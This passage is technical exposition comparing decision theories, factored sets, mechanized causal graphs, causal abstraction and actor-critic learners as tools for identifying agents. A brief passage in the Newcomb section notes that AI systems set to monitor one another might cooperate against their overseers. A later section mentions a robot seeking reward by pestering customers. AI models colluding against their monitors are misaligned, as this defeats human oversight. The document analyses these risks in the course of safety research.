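The third rule in the table shows why the prediction has to be about the rule. Suppose the predictor tried to fill the box exactly when the player would actually take only that box. A player who takes only that box when it is empty, and both boxes when it is full, would prove every prediction wrong. The graph would also have a cycle, because the choice and the prediction would depend on each other. A prediction about what the player would do on seeing a full box can be correct. The predictor expects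 this player to take both boxes, so it leaves the box empty, and the player takes only the empty box.

The last of the three problems is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with identical source code. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "changing my policy" here. In the physical sense, it means changing what the code does in one machine, which leaves the twin as it was. In the logical sense, it means changing what the code does wherever it runs, which changes the twin too. Functional decision theory uses the logical sense. Combining three ways of calculating with two ways of treating observations gives six theories:

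| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| evidential | one box | both | cooperate |
| causal | both | both | defect |
| functional, with updating | one box | both | cooperate |
| updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

The decision theories require different kinds of knowledge. For evidential decision theory, observing similar players is enough. For the causal version, one can randomly assign acts to players, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignment. The updateless causal version requires assigning whole decision rules. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say, even in principle, how to learn the effects of logical interventions by experiment. This is a serious gap because the framework defines agents in terms of experiments.

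The difference also matters in practice. MacDermott and colleagues mention proposals to keep AI systems honest by having them monitor one another, with each system gaining if it exposes the others. If the systems treat their decisions as linked, they may cooperate against their overseers instead.

### Whether the prediction follows the rule

All this assumes an arrow from the decision rule to the prediction, and a 99% success rate doesn't prove that it exists. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) asks which theory a policymaker should teach a whole population. The answer depends on how much more likely the predictor is to expect a player to take both boxes if the population is taught causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory does better if this increase in probability is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one,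 here 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, the increase is zero, and people who learn causal decision theory end up $1,000 ahead on average. If the prediction follows the rule with 99% accuracy, the increase is 0.98, and they end up $979,000 behind on average.

A policymaker would have to run the experiment to find out. A log of past games might also help, because it has the same form as the telegraph log. Suppose 30% of players take one box and the predictor is right 99% of the time about both groups. Whether the predictor is right is then independent of the act but not of the prediction, since predictions of one box come true 97.7% of the time and predictions of two boxes 99.6% of the time. Garrabrant's method therefore places the act strictly before the prediction, although the prediction happens first. The inferred order fits the player's decision rule, which the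 predictor could examine before predicting. Because the player observes nothing before choosing, the log can't be used to distinguish the act from that rule.

Suppose the predictor detects each player's early inclination perfectly, 30% of players are inclined to take one box, and one player in ten switches while deliberating. The predictor is then right about 79% of the players who take one box and 95% of those who take both. Whether it is right depends on the choice but is independent of the prediction, so the method places the prediction before the choice. A player who switches after the examination can't change what is in the box.

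The order therefore depends on whether the predictor is equally accurate about both groups. Neal assumes equal accuracy for simplicity and notes that others allow the two accuracies to differ. An exact match could also be a coincidence, as with the telegraph.

### When an agent observes something

Conditioning on the full box leads players astray in the transparent version, yet people condition on what they see all the time without harm. Garrabrant offers a criterion for when this is safe. Let *A* be the partition of worlds by which option the agent takes, and let *W* be a partition that captures everything the agent cares about. *A observes* an event *E* with respect to *W* if two conditions hold:

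1. *A* is orthogonal to whether *E* happens.
2. Given that *E* doesn't happen, *A* is orthogonal to *W*.

Under the definition, an agent can decide as if *E* were true, even if it isn't, when its choice can't affect whether *E* happens and makes no difference to anything it cares about if *E* doesn't happen.

A mouse on firm ground that sees the cheese before it moves meets both conditions. Let the factors be where the cheese is, what the mouse does if it sees the cheese on the right, and what it does if it sees the cheese on the left. The plan for cheese on the right is a separate factor from the cheese's location and has no effect if the cheese is on the left, so the mouse can choose this plan as if the cheese were on the right. For an agent to observe which side the cheese is on, and not just a single event, its options must split into parts that each matter in only one possible case.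 Garrabrant compares these parts to subagents.

For the transparent boxes, Garrabrant states only that the first condition fails. We can see why in a small factored set whose factors are the player's plan for a full box, the player's plan for an empty box, and whether the predictor makes a mistake. Whether the box is full depends on the plan for a full box and on the mistake, so that plan isn't orthogonal to the box's being full. The second condition holds because the money in an empty-box world depends only on the plan for an empty box. The argument for taking both boxes assumes that the box is full, but a player who plans to take both when it is full will find it empty 99% of the time.

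The second condition fails in a different puzzle, described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would hand over the $100 on tails.

| Coin | Would pay on tails | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| heads | +$10,000 | $0 |
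| tails | −$100 | $0 |

Before the toss, the plan to pay after tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses the agent $100. In a factored set with the coin and the plan as factors, the plan is orthogonal to the coin, so the first condition holds. But in the heads worlds, the plan determines whether the agent receives $10,000, so by Garrabrant's definition the agent hasn't observed tails, even if it can see the coin.

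This doesn't show that the agent should pay. Someone who refuses can say that they care only about what happens now that the coin has landed. In the factored set, this means choosing a coarser *W* that puts all the heads worlds in one group. *W* is then constant given heads, so the second condition holds and the agent can keep its $100. Under this definition, the dispute about mugging is therefore about what the agent cares about. Choosing a different *W* doesn't help with the transparent boxes, because the first condition doesn't mention *W*.

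The answer also depends on which worlds the modeler includes. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", which pays $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. An agent that must fix its plan before learning which of the two it will meet should plan to refuse Omega if the chance of meeting No-mega is above about one third. Garrabrant suggests that real agents may assume orthogonality where it holds approximately. For example, someone looking at an ordinary coin can ignore what their choice would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

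MacDermott and colleagues classify a decision theory as either updating on observations or not. Garrabrant's criterion can give different results for different observations. This fits embedded agents better, because only some of what they observe depends on predictions of them.

### A free choice or a responsive rule

In Garrabrant's definition, an agent's choice must be orthogonal to the facts it observes. In a mechanized graph, a system counts as an agent because its decision rule responds to facts. These ideas conflict for the live mouse from the set with 64 worlds. The history of its choice contains both the ice rule and the cheese rule, so its choice is orthogonal to neither. By Garrabrant's definition, the mouse fails to observe exactly the facts it adapts to. The clockwork mouse meets the orthogonality requirement, but only because its choice never varies.

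One way to reconcile them is to treat the mouse's whole policy as its choice. The ice and cheese rules have sixteen combinations, and a policy assigns left or right to each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies. If the policy is a factor of its own, it is orthogonal to both rules and counterfactable, so it is clear what it would mean for the policy to be different. Each of the policy's sixteen parts matters only under one combination of rules. The mouse therefore observes the rules, and its direction still depends on them.

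This settles the conflict over observation but leaves out what made the mouse an agent, which is that it has its policy *because* of what the policy leads to. The 65,536 policies include the live mouse's, two clockwork ones and one that avoids cheese whenever it can, and in the factored set they are all values of one factor. To represent that dependence, the policy's history would have to include facts about its consequences, and then the policy would no longer be orthogonal to them. Adding a more general policy above it would recreate the problem at that level.

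The same gap appears in Garrabrant's own writing. In his post for MIRI, he describes an agent as choosing based on the consequences it models, which is a responsive rule. In his definition of observation, he takes the choice as given and asks what it can affect.

Causal modellers switch between the two descriptions. Kenton and colleagues call the game graph a decision-theoretic representation of a system and the mechanized graph a physical one. In a game graph, a decision has no equation, and the decision-maker can pick any rule. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) makes the switch explicit. It starts from an "independent" mechanized graph, with no arrows between mechanisms, and adds arrows into each decision rule from the facts and other rules the agent takes into account. An agent may respond to the same facts with different rules.

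Someone deciding what to do can't treat their own answer as already settled by the facts, so they see their decision as a free choice. An outside observer sees it as a responsive rule. A predictor needs the observer's view, and a player who wants to take the predictor into account needs both. This player can work out what to do by choosing among whole policies, but that method doesn't help an observer decide whether there is a player at all.

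### When only the rule has an effect

Embedded agents can influence others by being predictable as well as by acting. In one of the two examples that violate Kenton and colleagues' first assumption, an agent influences others only by being predictable, and Algorithm 2 misses it.

A baker decides each morning whether to unlock the gate to a shortcut through her yard. A driver chooses his route before he can see the gate. The shortcut takes him 10 minutes less than the main road if the gate is open and 5 minutes more if it is locked. Whenever he goes that way, he drops off the baker's mail, which saves her 20 minutes. The gate affects the driver's time, and the driver's route affects both his own time and the baker's.

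On any given morning, the gate makes no difference to the baker. If someone locks it overnight, the driver comes anyway and she gets her mail. The object-level graph has no path from the gate to her time. But if she kept the gate locked every day, the driver would learn to use the main road. Her decision rule affects his, which affects his route and, through it, her time.

Algorithm 2 would label both the gate and the baker's time as chance variables, leaving the driver as the only agent. This is because Algorithm 1 holds the driver's rule fixed when it tests for an arrow, in this case whether the baker's rule responds to what she gains from the driver's visits. With that rule fixed, unlocking the gate gains her nothing, so she has no reason to respond.

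An experimenter who left the driver free to adapt could identify the baker as an agent. If his visits started to delay her by 20 minutes instead of saving her that time, a shrewd baker would lock the gate. But this experiment doesn't fit easily into the graph, because the baker is responding to the way his rule depends on hers, and the graph has no variable for that dependence. Fixing his rule removes the dependence, and with it her reason for choosing one rule over another. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence and how to extend Algorithm 2 to them.

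Newcomb's problem contains the same path, from the player's rule through the prediction to the player's money. Kenton and colleagues don't apply their algorithms to it, but the result is easy to work out. When Algorithm 1 tests the player's rule, it fixes how the predictor fills the box. A player who follows functional decision theory and knows this will take both boxes, just like a follower of causal decision theory. The algorithm still finds an agent, because the player's choice determines whether they get the $1,000. But it draws the same graph for both players, although normally only the follower of functional decision theory gets the million.

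In a variant without the transparent box, the player says "one" or "two" and then collects whatever is in the opaque box. The predictor has already filled the box if it expected the answer "one", so the answer itself has no effect on the money. A follower of functional decision theory would say "one", and would say "two" if the predictor rewarded that instead. This player adapts to the consequences of its policy as well as a mouse does, yet the algorithm would label the answer a chance variable.

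Factored sets represent this kind of influence without special treatment. If the baker's rule is a factor, it is in the history of the driver's rule, and therefore in the history of the time she saves. But if the gate opened and closed with the frost, the frost would be in both histories too, and the factored set wouldn't show that only the baker has something to gain.

People seldom meet accurate predictors or copies of themselves. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet both more often, because others can duplicate or inspect their code. An experiment that holds everyone else's rules fixed may remove the influence that such a system relies on. Finding no decision in that experiment is therefore weak evidence that no agent is there.

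## A gas and its temperature: variables computed from other variables

Agents often respond to summaries. A firm tracks average prices instead of every sale, and a person in a cold room reacts to the temperature, not the energy of each air molecule. A model of such an agent may need both the summary and the details. Causal graphs have trouble representing both, because the details determine the summary exactly. In a factored set, every function of the factors is already a variable.

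Garrabrant and colleagues use a gas as their example. Let *X* be the list of the particles' energies, *Y* their mean, which stands for the temperature, and *Z* a thermometer reading that equals the mean plus a random error. Three facts hold:

- Given the mean, the reading is independent of the list. Once someone knows the temperature, learning which particles are fast doesn't help them predict the reading.
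- Given the list, the reading is independent of the mean. Anyone who knows every energy can calculate the mean, so hearing it adds nothing.
- The reading is not independent of the list and the mean taken together.

D-separation can't reproduce all three because it obeys the *intersection axiom*, under which *Z* is independent of *X* and *Y* together if it is independent of *X* given *Y* and of *Y* given *X*. Suppose a path from the reading to the list or the mean is unblocked when nothing is known. This path has no colliders, and it first reaches either the mean or one of the particles. If it reaches the mean first, it hasn't passed through any particle, so knowing the list can't block that part of the path. If it reaches a particle first, it hasn't passed through the mean, so knowing the mean can't block that part. Either way, the graph lacks one of the two conditional independences. Adding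 hidden variables doesn't help, because the argument holds whatever else lies on the path.

The axiom also holds for probabilities, as long as every combination of values is possible. In the gas, many combinations are impossible, such as a high mean with every particle at rest. Any exact function rules out combinations in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention computer programs and images, whose pixels determine the positions of the objects.

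### Two particles and a faulty thermometer

A smaller gas, which isn't in the paper, lets us check everything by hand. Two particles, *A* and *B*, each have an energy of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Their total energy is *S*. The thermometer reading *R* is *S* plus an error *E*, which is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The probability that *R* = 2 is 0.19 overall, 0.9 if *S* = 2, and 0.1 if *S* = 1, regardless of which particle has the energy.

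One could draw arrows from both particles to *S* and from *S* to *R*. Knowing *S* then correctly blocks every path from the particles to *R*, but knowing both particles doesn't block the arrow from *S* to *R*. One could instead draw arrows from each particle to both *S* and *R*, with none between *S* and *R*. Knowing the particles then separates *S* from *R*, but knowing *S* no longer separates the particles from *R*. An older rule, D-separation with a capital D, allows for variables determined exactly by their direct causes, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that it doesn't cover this case either.

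For the factored set, take *A*, *B* and *E* as the factors, which gives eight worlds. The histories are:

| What is known | History of the two particles | History of *S* | History of *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | *A*, *B* | *A*, *B* | *A*, *B*, *E* |
| *S* is 0 or 2 | none | none | *E* |
| *S* is 1 | *A*, *B* | none | *E* |
| both particles | none | none | *E* |

If the sum is 0 or 2, it determines both energies, so the particles have an empty history. If the sum is 1, either particle may have the energy, but neither particle's energy can change without the other's changing too. The error can still vary freely, so the reading's history contains only the error.

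All three facts about the gas follow from the table. Given *S*, the particles and the reading never share a factor. Given the particles, *S* and the reading don't share one either. With nothing known, the reading shares *A* and *B* with both the particles and *S*. The factored set also correctly represents the particles as independent until someone learns that their sum is 1. A reading of 1 connects all three factors. It leaves three worlds, in each of which exactly one of *A*, *B* and *E* is 1, so no factor can change alone.

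Garrabrant and colleagues call this framework *factored space models*, a reformulation of finite factored sets. The fundamental theorem guarantees that such answers are right in general, including for variables such as *A* + *B*, for which d-separation is undefined unless they are added as nodes. They call orthogonality *structural independence*. It doesn't obey the intersection axiom, which is an advantage when some variables are exact functions of others.

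### Temperature and "bleen"

The sum and the pair of particles have the same history, so they are simultaneous in structural time, and the order alone doesn't show which is the summary. Garrabrant and colleagues give a smaller example, with a single factor that can be 0, 1 or 2 and a second variable for whether it is above 0. Both variables have that one factor as their history. Their histories differ only after conditioning, because the summary has an empty history given the detailed variable, while the detailed variable may still vary given the summary.

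Shared histories cause a bigger problem when we ask which summaries are worth having. Garrabrant used structural time to argue that a symbol's color is more basic than whether it is "grue" or "bleen", categories that mix color with digit. The gas has a similar mixed variable, which is whether the two particles have equal energies. Each particle's energy comes strictly before this variable, as color comes before "bleen", but it also comes strictly before the sum of the energies. By this criterion, temperature is no more basic than "bleen", although physicists have good reason to use it.

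The sum's relation to the thermometer sets it apart. Given the sum, the reading is independent of the particles. Given only that the energies are equal, the reading still depends on them, because both may be 0 or both may be 1. The sum is the coarsest function of the particles with this property, since any coarser function would group together sums that lead to different readings. A factored set can therefore single out temperature, using conditional independence instead of structural time. The result is relative to a particular instrument, because the same method would single out *A* if the device responded to *A* alone.

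### Why graph modelers leave the sum out

Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring variables to be *logically independent*, meaning no value of one may rule out a value of another. A sum of 2 rules out an energy of 0 for either particle, so a modeler has to leave out either the sum or the particles' energies.

Their method depends on this requirement because Algorithm 1 tests for an arrow between two variables by fixing all the others. To find out whether *A* directly affects *R*, it would have to change *A* while holding *B* at 0 and *S* at 1, but with those values *A* can only be 1.

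Exact dependence between causes and effects is less of an obstacle for experimenters. If a laboratory report always matches Cheryl's potassium deficiency, someone can falsify the report and see that she eats bananas as often as before. Garrabrant allows for this when he says that Pearl's methods lack tools for such variables unless one has data from interventions. But an experimenter can't change a sum separately from its parts, because changing the sum requires changing at least one of them.

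Kenton and colleagues also require a clear procedure for setting each variable, and "set the sum to 1" is unclear because it could mean giving the energy to *A* or to *B*. The ambiguity is harmless for the thermometer, which reacts the same way to both. But if *A* were next to a valve and escaped whenever its energy was 1, the effect of setting the sum to 1 on *A*'s escape would depend on which of the two got the energy.

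With a factored set we can work out what the sum is independent of, but "if the sum had been 1" still has two meanings. In Garrabrant's terms, the sum isn't counterfactable, because a sum of 1 doesn't determine the particles' energies.

Other researchers have extended causal models with constraints between variables. Garrabrant and colleagues object that these extensions cover only a fixed list of variables and have no counterpart to d-separation.

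### Two models and a map between them

A graph modeler who needs both levels can draw a graph for each and specify how they correspond, an approach called *causal abstraction*. Beckers and Halpern (2018) ask in *Abstracting Causal Models* when a model of beliefs and desires faithfully summarizes a model of neurons, or when a model of voting blocs faithfully summarizes a model of voters.

The basic requirement is that intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing the outcome gives the same result as summarizing the intervention first and then applying it to the coarse model. In the small gas, setting *A* to 1 and *B* to 0 gives a reading of 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. The corresponding intervention in the coarse model sets *S* to 1 and gives the same probabilities.

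A sum or an average passes this test only if the details it leaves out make no difference to what follows. Beckers and Halpern discuss a linear case from earlier work by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, which a thermometer with two sensors can illustrate. Suppose *A* adds 0.7 of its energy to one sensor's reading and 0.3 to the other's, while *B* adds 0.2 and 0.8. Each particle's fractions add up to 1, so the average reading depends only on the average energy. If *B* added 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the average reading would be twice as high with all the energy in *A* as with the same energy in *B*, so the average energy would be a poor predictor of what the sensors show.

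Some interventions have no counterpart at the coarse level. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, two advertisements influence 99 voters in three groups of 33. The coarse model records only how many votes each group casts for a proposition and whether it passes. This works if experimenters intervene only on the advertisements. Forcing the third voter to vote yes doesn't correspond to any clear change in the coarse model. Likewise, setting only *A* to 1 leaves the sum at 1 or 2, so it isn't an intervention on the sum.

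Rubenstein's group let the modeler choose the map between states and the map between interventions separately. Beckers and Halpern show that very different models can then count as equivalent, because a convenient choice of probabilities or interventions hides the difference. In their stricter definitions, the map between states determines the map between interventions. The version they expect to be most useful, *constructive abstraction*, sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, possibly leaving some out, and computes each coarse variable from its own group.

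In causal abstraction, the map between the two models, rather than either model, specifies that temperature is a mean of energies. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that causal abstraction separates models from maps because a single graph can't represent both levels. Their framework puts both levels in one model, so one can ask directly whether a coarse variable is independent of a detailed one.

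### Maps that fit any network

Causal abstraction has become influential in research on neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the search for understandable algorithms inside trained networks. Here the network is the detailed model and the proposed algorithm is the coarse one.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a language model adds two-digit numbers by working out separately whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. The researcher runs the model on both problems, copies the activity that supposedly represents the carry from the 18 + 11 run into the 27 + 64 run, and lets that run continue. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 81 instead of 91. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

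Swaps are necessary because inputs and outputs alone don't reveal the algorithm, as with the live mouse and the clockwork mouse. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) shows this with networks that process images of three handwritten digits in red or green ink. For any algorithm an observer proposes, some network fits all the observations but departs from the algorithm's predictions on at least 36% of the interventions considered. More observations don't lower this figure.

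A network rarely stores each variable of an algorithm in its own neurons. *Distributed alignment search* therefore learns a reversible map from a layer's activity to new coordinates, and swaps some of those coordinates instead of neurons. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that for every possible output each layer has some activity that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. If a layer still contains the whole input, a flexible enough map can calculate the algorithm's variables from it, even if the network doesn't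 calculate them. The map can then give an activity that leads to the required output.

Their experiments go further than the theorem, since the method also succeeded on networks that couldn't perform the task. Language models had to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, so the map had probably memorized much of what it needed.

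Limiting the maps to linear ones doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activity. Activity along one direction might differ between problems with and without a carry, while changing activity along another shifts the answer by ten. If the map connects them, swapping the supposed carry changes the answer as predicted, even though the network doesn't normally use one direction to control the other.

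They found such a case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that solves 99.1% of two-digit additions. Rotations had failed to locate a carry in this model, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to locate one. When they deleted the two dimensions of activity that the map used, the model still solved 98.8% of the problems. Those dimensions are evidently not necessary for addition, though networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

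High accuracy therefore shows that a coarse description *can* control the network, but not that the network works that way. Testing on unfamiliar inputs and deleting the supposed variable provide further evidence. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the single score by separating the inputs where an interpretation holds from those where it fails.

Treating every function as a variable, as factored sets do, doesn't solve this problem. If the factors are the digits of the two numbers, "the last digits add up to more than 9" is a variable whether or not the network uses it. If every layer keeps all the information about the input, every layer separates all the possible inputs, so all the layers are the same partition and the factored set can't show which layer computes what. It would need extra factors for the researcher's swaps, just as the mouse needed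 a factor for the hand that pushes it. Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in applying their ideas to neural networks but don't do so in their paper.

### One mouse at two levels

The mouse on the ice can show how each framework handles an agent at two levels of detail. Suppose the mouse tosses a coin to decide which forefoot to lead with. Its *movement* consists of a direction and a leading foot, and only the direction affects how the ice responds.

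In the factored set with 64 worlds, the toss becomes a fifth factor and doubles the number of worlds. The history of the direction contains the ice rule and the cheese rule, and the history of the movement contains the toss as well. The direction therefore comes strictly before the movement, which agrees with Garrabrant's idea that coarse variables tend to come first. Both variables pass the translated terminal-edge test. If the ice behaves the same whatever the direction, the cheese rule disappears from both conditional histories. The movement determines the direction, so the model also shows that they are two descriptions of one decision.

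Less sensible variables pass the test too. One is whether the mouse either goes right with its left foot first or goes left with its right foot first. This variable depends on the cheese rule when the direction matters, and only on the toss when it doesn't. A factored set that counts every partition as a variable will contain many such "decisions", and the test doesn't identify which of them best describes the mouse.

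A mechanized graph can't include both the direction and the movement, because nobody can set the direction to left and the movement to "right, left foot first". So the modeler has to draw two graphs. Algorithms 1 and 2 find a decision in each, with the cheese as its utility, but neither graph shows that both describe the same animal.

Causal abstraction can supply the missing connection by mapping each movement to its direction. Beckers and Halpern define abstraction for graphs without cycles, but note that the definitions also work for models whose equations always have exactly one solution. The mouse's two mechanized graphs have no cycles, so the definitions could in principle be used to relate them. They wouldn't cover agents whose rules adapt to each other if several equilibria are possible.

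However, even a faithful map can change the labels. Beckers and Halpern count leaving out a variable as one kind of constructive abstraction. Suppose a modeler leaves out the cheese and its mechanism and keeps only the mouse's direction and position. The smaller model correctly predicts the result of every intervention it can express. But Algorithm 2 now labels position, which was a means in the larger model, as the utility, because the mouse still changes direction when the ice changes and position no longer has any effects in the graph.

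Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. They hold that "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to a choice of variables. If the modeler leaves out a decision instead, the algorithm labels its direct effects as decisions. So far they have worked through one example, the slot machine, and they hope to study how leaving out variables changes game graphs.

This relativity is a serious limitation for anyone trying to identify an agent's goal, because the answer can depend on which variables the model includes. The factored set includes both the cheese and the position in one model, and the test still classifies the position as a means. But this works only because the modeler included the cheese rule among the factors. Neither framework lets us discover a goal that the model leaves out.

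The difference between them matters more when a summary affects the details it summarizes. For example, anxiety summarizes many facts about a person's body, and a person who notices it may breathe more slowly, which changes some of those facts. With causal abstraction, the anxiety belongs to one model and the individual breath to another, so no arrow can connect them. A factored set can contain both, and the anxiety at one moment can share factors with a breath at the next. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a similar case, language models that reason about their own reasoning. They speculate that such systems may not have separate levels, and that a theory of causality across levels could help explain agents whose models of their actions' consequences cause those actions.

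## An actor-critic learner: one agent or two

Actor-critic methods are a common way to train a system with rewards, using two parts. Training pushes the critic to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and pushes the actor to pick the action with the highest prediction. The whole system seems to pursue reward, although neither part has reward as its own target. Kenton and colleagues use a version with a single action to test their method on a system with more than one adapting part.

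Suppose, in an example that isn't in the paper, that a delivery robot takes either the lift or the ramp. It arrives early 20% of the time by the ramp, 70% by a fast lift and 10% by a slow lift. The customer wants the delivery either early or late, and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if the robot comes at the right time and with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. If the lift is fast and the customer wants the delivery early, taking the lift earns the robot an average reward of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

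| Lift | Customer wants it | Prediction for lift | Prediction for ramp | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | early | 0.66 | 0.26 | lift |
| fast | late | 0.34 | 0.74 | ramp |
| slow | early | 0.18 | 0.26 | ramp |
| slow | late | 0.82 | 0.74 | lift |

### Why the algorithms find two agents

The model has six object-level variables. *Q* is the critic's pair of predictions, *A* the action, *S* the arrival time and *R* the reward. *Y* is the prediction for the action taken, which the actor tries to maximize. *W* is −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when the critic's prediction matches the reward. The action affects the arrival time, which affects the reward. The actor's rule adapts to the critic's rule over earlier rounds.

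Algorithm 1 tests each pair of variables while holding all the others fixed, including the other rules. Suppose the lift is fast and the customer wants an early delivery. If the lift becomes slow, the critic's best prediction for the lift drops from 0.66 to 0.18, so the arrival mechanism has an arrow to the critic's rule. It has no arrow to the actor's rule, because with the predictions held at 0.66 and 0.26, the actor keeps taking the lift however slow it gets. A slow lift normally changes the actor's behavior, but only by changing the critic's rule first.

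Two arrows are terminal. One runs from the mechanism of *Y* to the actor's rule. If an experimenter reversed the sign of *Y*, the actor would switch to the ramp, even if *Y* no longer affected *W*. The other runs from the mechanism of *W* to the critic's rule. If the experimenter compared the critic's predictions with half the reward, the critic would halve its predictions. The arrow from the arrival mechanism to the critic's rule isn't terminal, because the critic stops responding to that mechanism once the reward no longer depends on the arrival time.

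The two terminal edges share no variable, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents. The actor has decision *A* and utility *Y*, and the critic has decision *Q* and utility *W*. The reward is a chance variable and is therefore neither agent's goal.

### One agent in a smaller model

Suppose the modeler leaves out *Q*, *Y* and *W*. Nothing holds the predictions fixed any more, so when the lift slows down, the critic adapts and the actor switches to the ramp. The experimenter finds arrows to the actor's rule from both the arrival mechanism and the reward mechanism, and the arrow from the reward mechanism is terminal. The algorithms identify one agent with decision *A* and utility *R*, as they did for the mouse.

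Kenton and colleagues call this smaller graph accurate but less detailed. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that it is a causal abstraction of the larger one. Both models give the same action for every setting of the arrival and reward mechanisms. But the smaller model can't represent interventions on the critic, such as swapping the two predictions in the first row of the table, which would make the robot take the ramp and earn 0.26 instead of 0.66.

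The proof assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both actions. Correct predictions are a best response for the critic, but not the only one, because *W* depends only on the prediction for the action taken. If the robot always takes the lift, predicting 0 for the ramp is also a best response. When the lift slows down, the prediction for the lift falls to 0.18, but the actor still chooses it because the prediction for the ramp is 0, even though the ramp would earn 0.26. A learner that occasionally tries the ramp avoids this problem.

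The critic must also not exploit its influence on the actor. If its predictions are accurate, its average squared error is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.22 when the robot takes the lift and 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19 when it takes the ramp. A critic that anticipated the actor's response could predict 0 for the lift, which would send the robot up the ramp and reduce the error. It would be using the effect of its rule on the actor's rule, as the baker does with her gate, and the pair would no longer behave like a single reward-maximizing agent.

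Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a coarse variable can't be a non-trivial agent if the rules of all the parts behind it are fixed. The proof assumes that the coarse model can set all its mechanisms and keeps all the information about the variable's direct causes. This result partly supports a guess that Zachary Kenton made in a comment on the online summary he wrote with colleagues. He expected that coarse-graining would not change whether a system contains any agents, though it could change how many there are and how the variables are labeled.

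### A missing incentive

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, privately raised the actor-critic case in 2019 as a problem for incentive analysis. This analysis uses a diagram with one agent to identify the variables on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. The agent may have a reason to control these variables as a means to its goal.

One seemingly reasonable diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as a chance variable. The path from *Q* to *W* then runs only through *Y*. The analysis wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the arrival time or the reward, when in fact the robot chooses its route based on the reward it expects. Someone relying on this diagram might also approve a robot that could get more reward by pestering customers.

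Kenton and colleagues trace the error to the missing agent, which their algorithms would have found. But adding the actor isn't enough to produce the right answer, because the actor's path runs from *A* to *Y* and the critic's from *Q* through *Y* to *W*, and neither includes the reward. They conclude that systems with several agents need a different concept of incentive, one that captures the joint influence of the actor and critic. The smaller graph is less detailed but more informative for this purpose, since its path from *A* through *S* to *R* shows the incentive immediately.

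### How labels depend on the list of variables

The labels here depend on which variables the model includes, as they did for the mouse when the modeler left out the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' own example of this is a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. Someone builds the thermometer from the blueprint, and it then gives correct or incorrect readings.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
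|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

The thermometer is a chance variable in the first model, a decision in the second and a utility in the third. These results are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the models. In the first, the mechanism is how builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer. In the second, it is which thermometer they build, and this changes if people start measuring temperature on another scale.

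All three models contain an agent, but a model with different variables may not. Suppose the manager of the robot's building models only the robot's route and the building's electricity use. The robot doesn't change its route when the lift starts to use more power, so the algorithms find no agent. The manager has learned only that the robot doesn't adapt to electricity use.

### A person and a robot with the same utility

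Algorithm 2 can also find too few agents. In Kenton and colleagues' example of an *assistance game*, a person and a robot have the same utility, but the robot has to infer the person's preferences from what the person does. They take turns to act, and each makes two decisions. Algorithm 2 merges them into one agent because the utility has terminal edges to all four decision rules.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that cycles among the decision rules might help distinguish one agent from two. A single agent that remembers what it has seen and done can work out its rules in order, starting with the last decision. The person and the robot can't do this, because the robot's best rule depends on how the person signals their preferences, and the best way to signal depends on how the robot interprets the signals.

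Merging them might still be right if they coordinated perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues examine this in a simpler game, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 1, each receives 2. If both choose 0, each receives 1. If their choices differ, they receive nothing. Agents that only respond to each other's choices can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for each. The pair therefore isn't equivalent to one agent, even though they have the same utility. Kenton and colleagues' assumption of a unique solution excludes this game.

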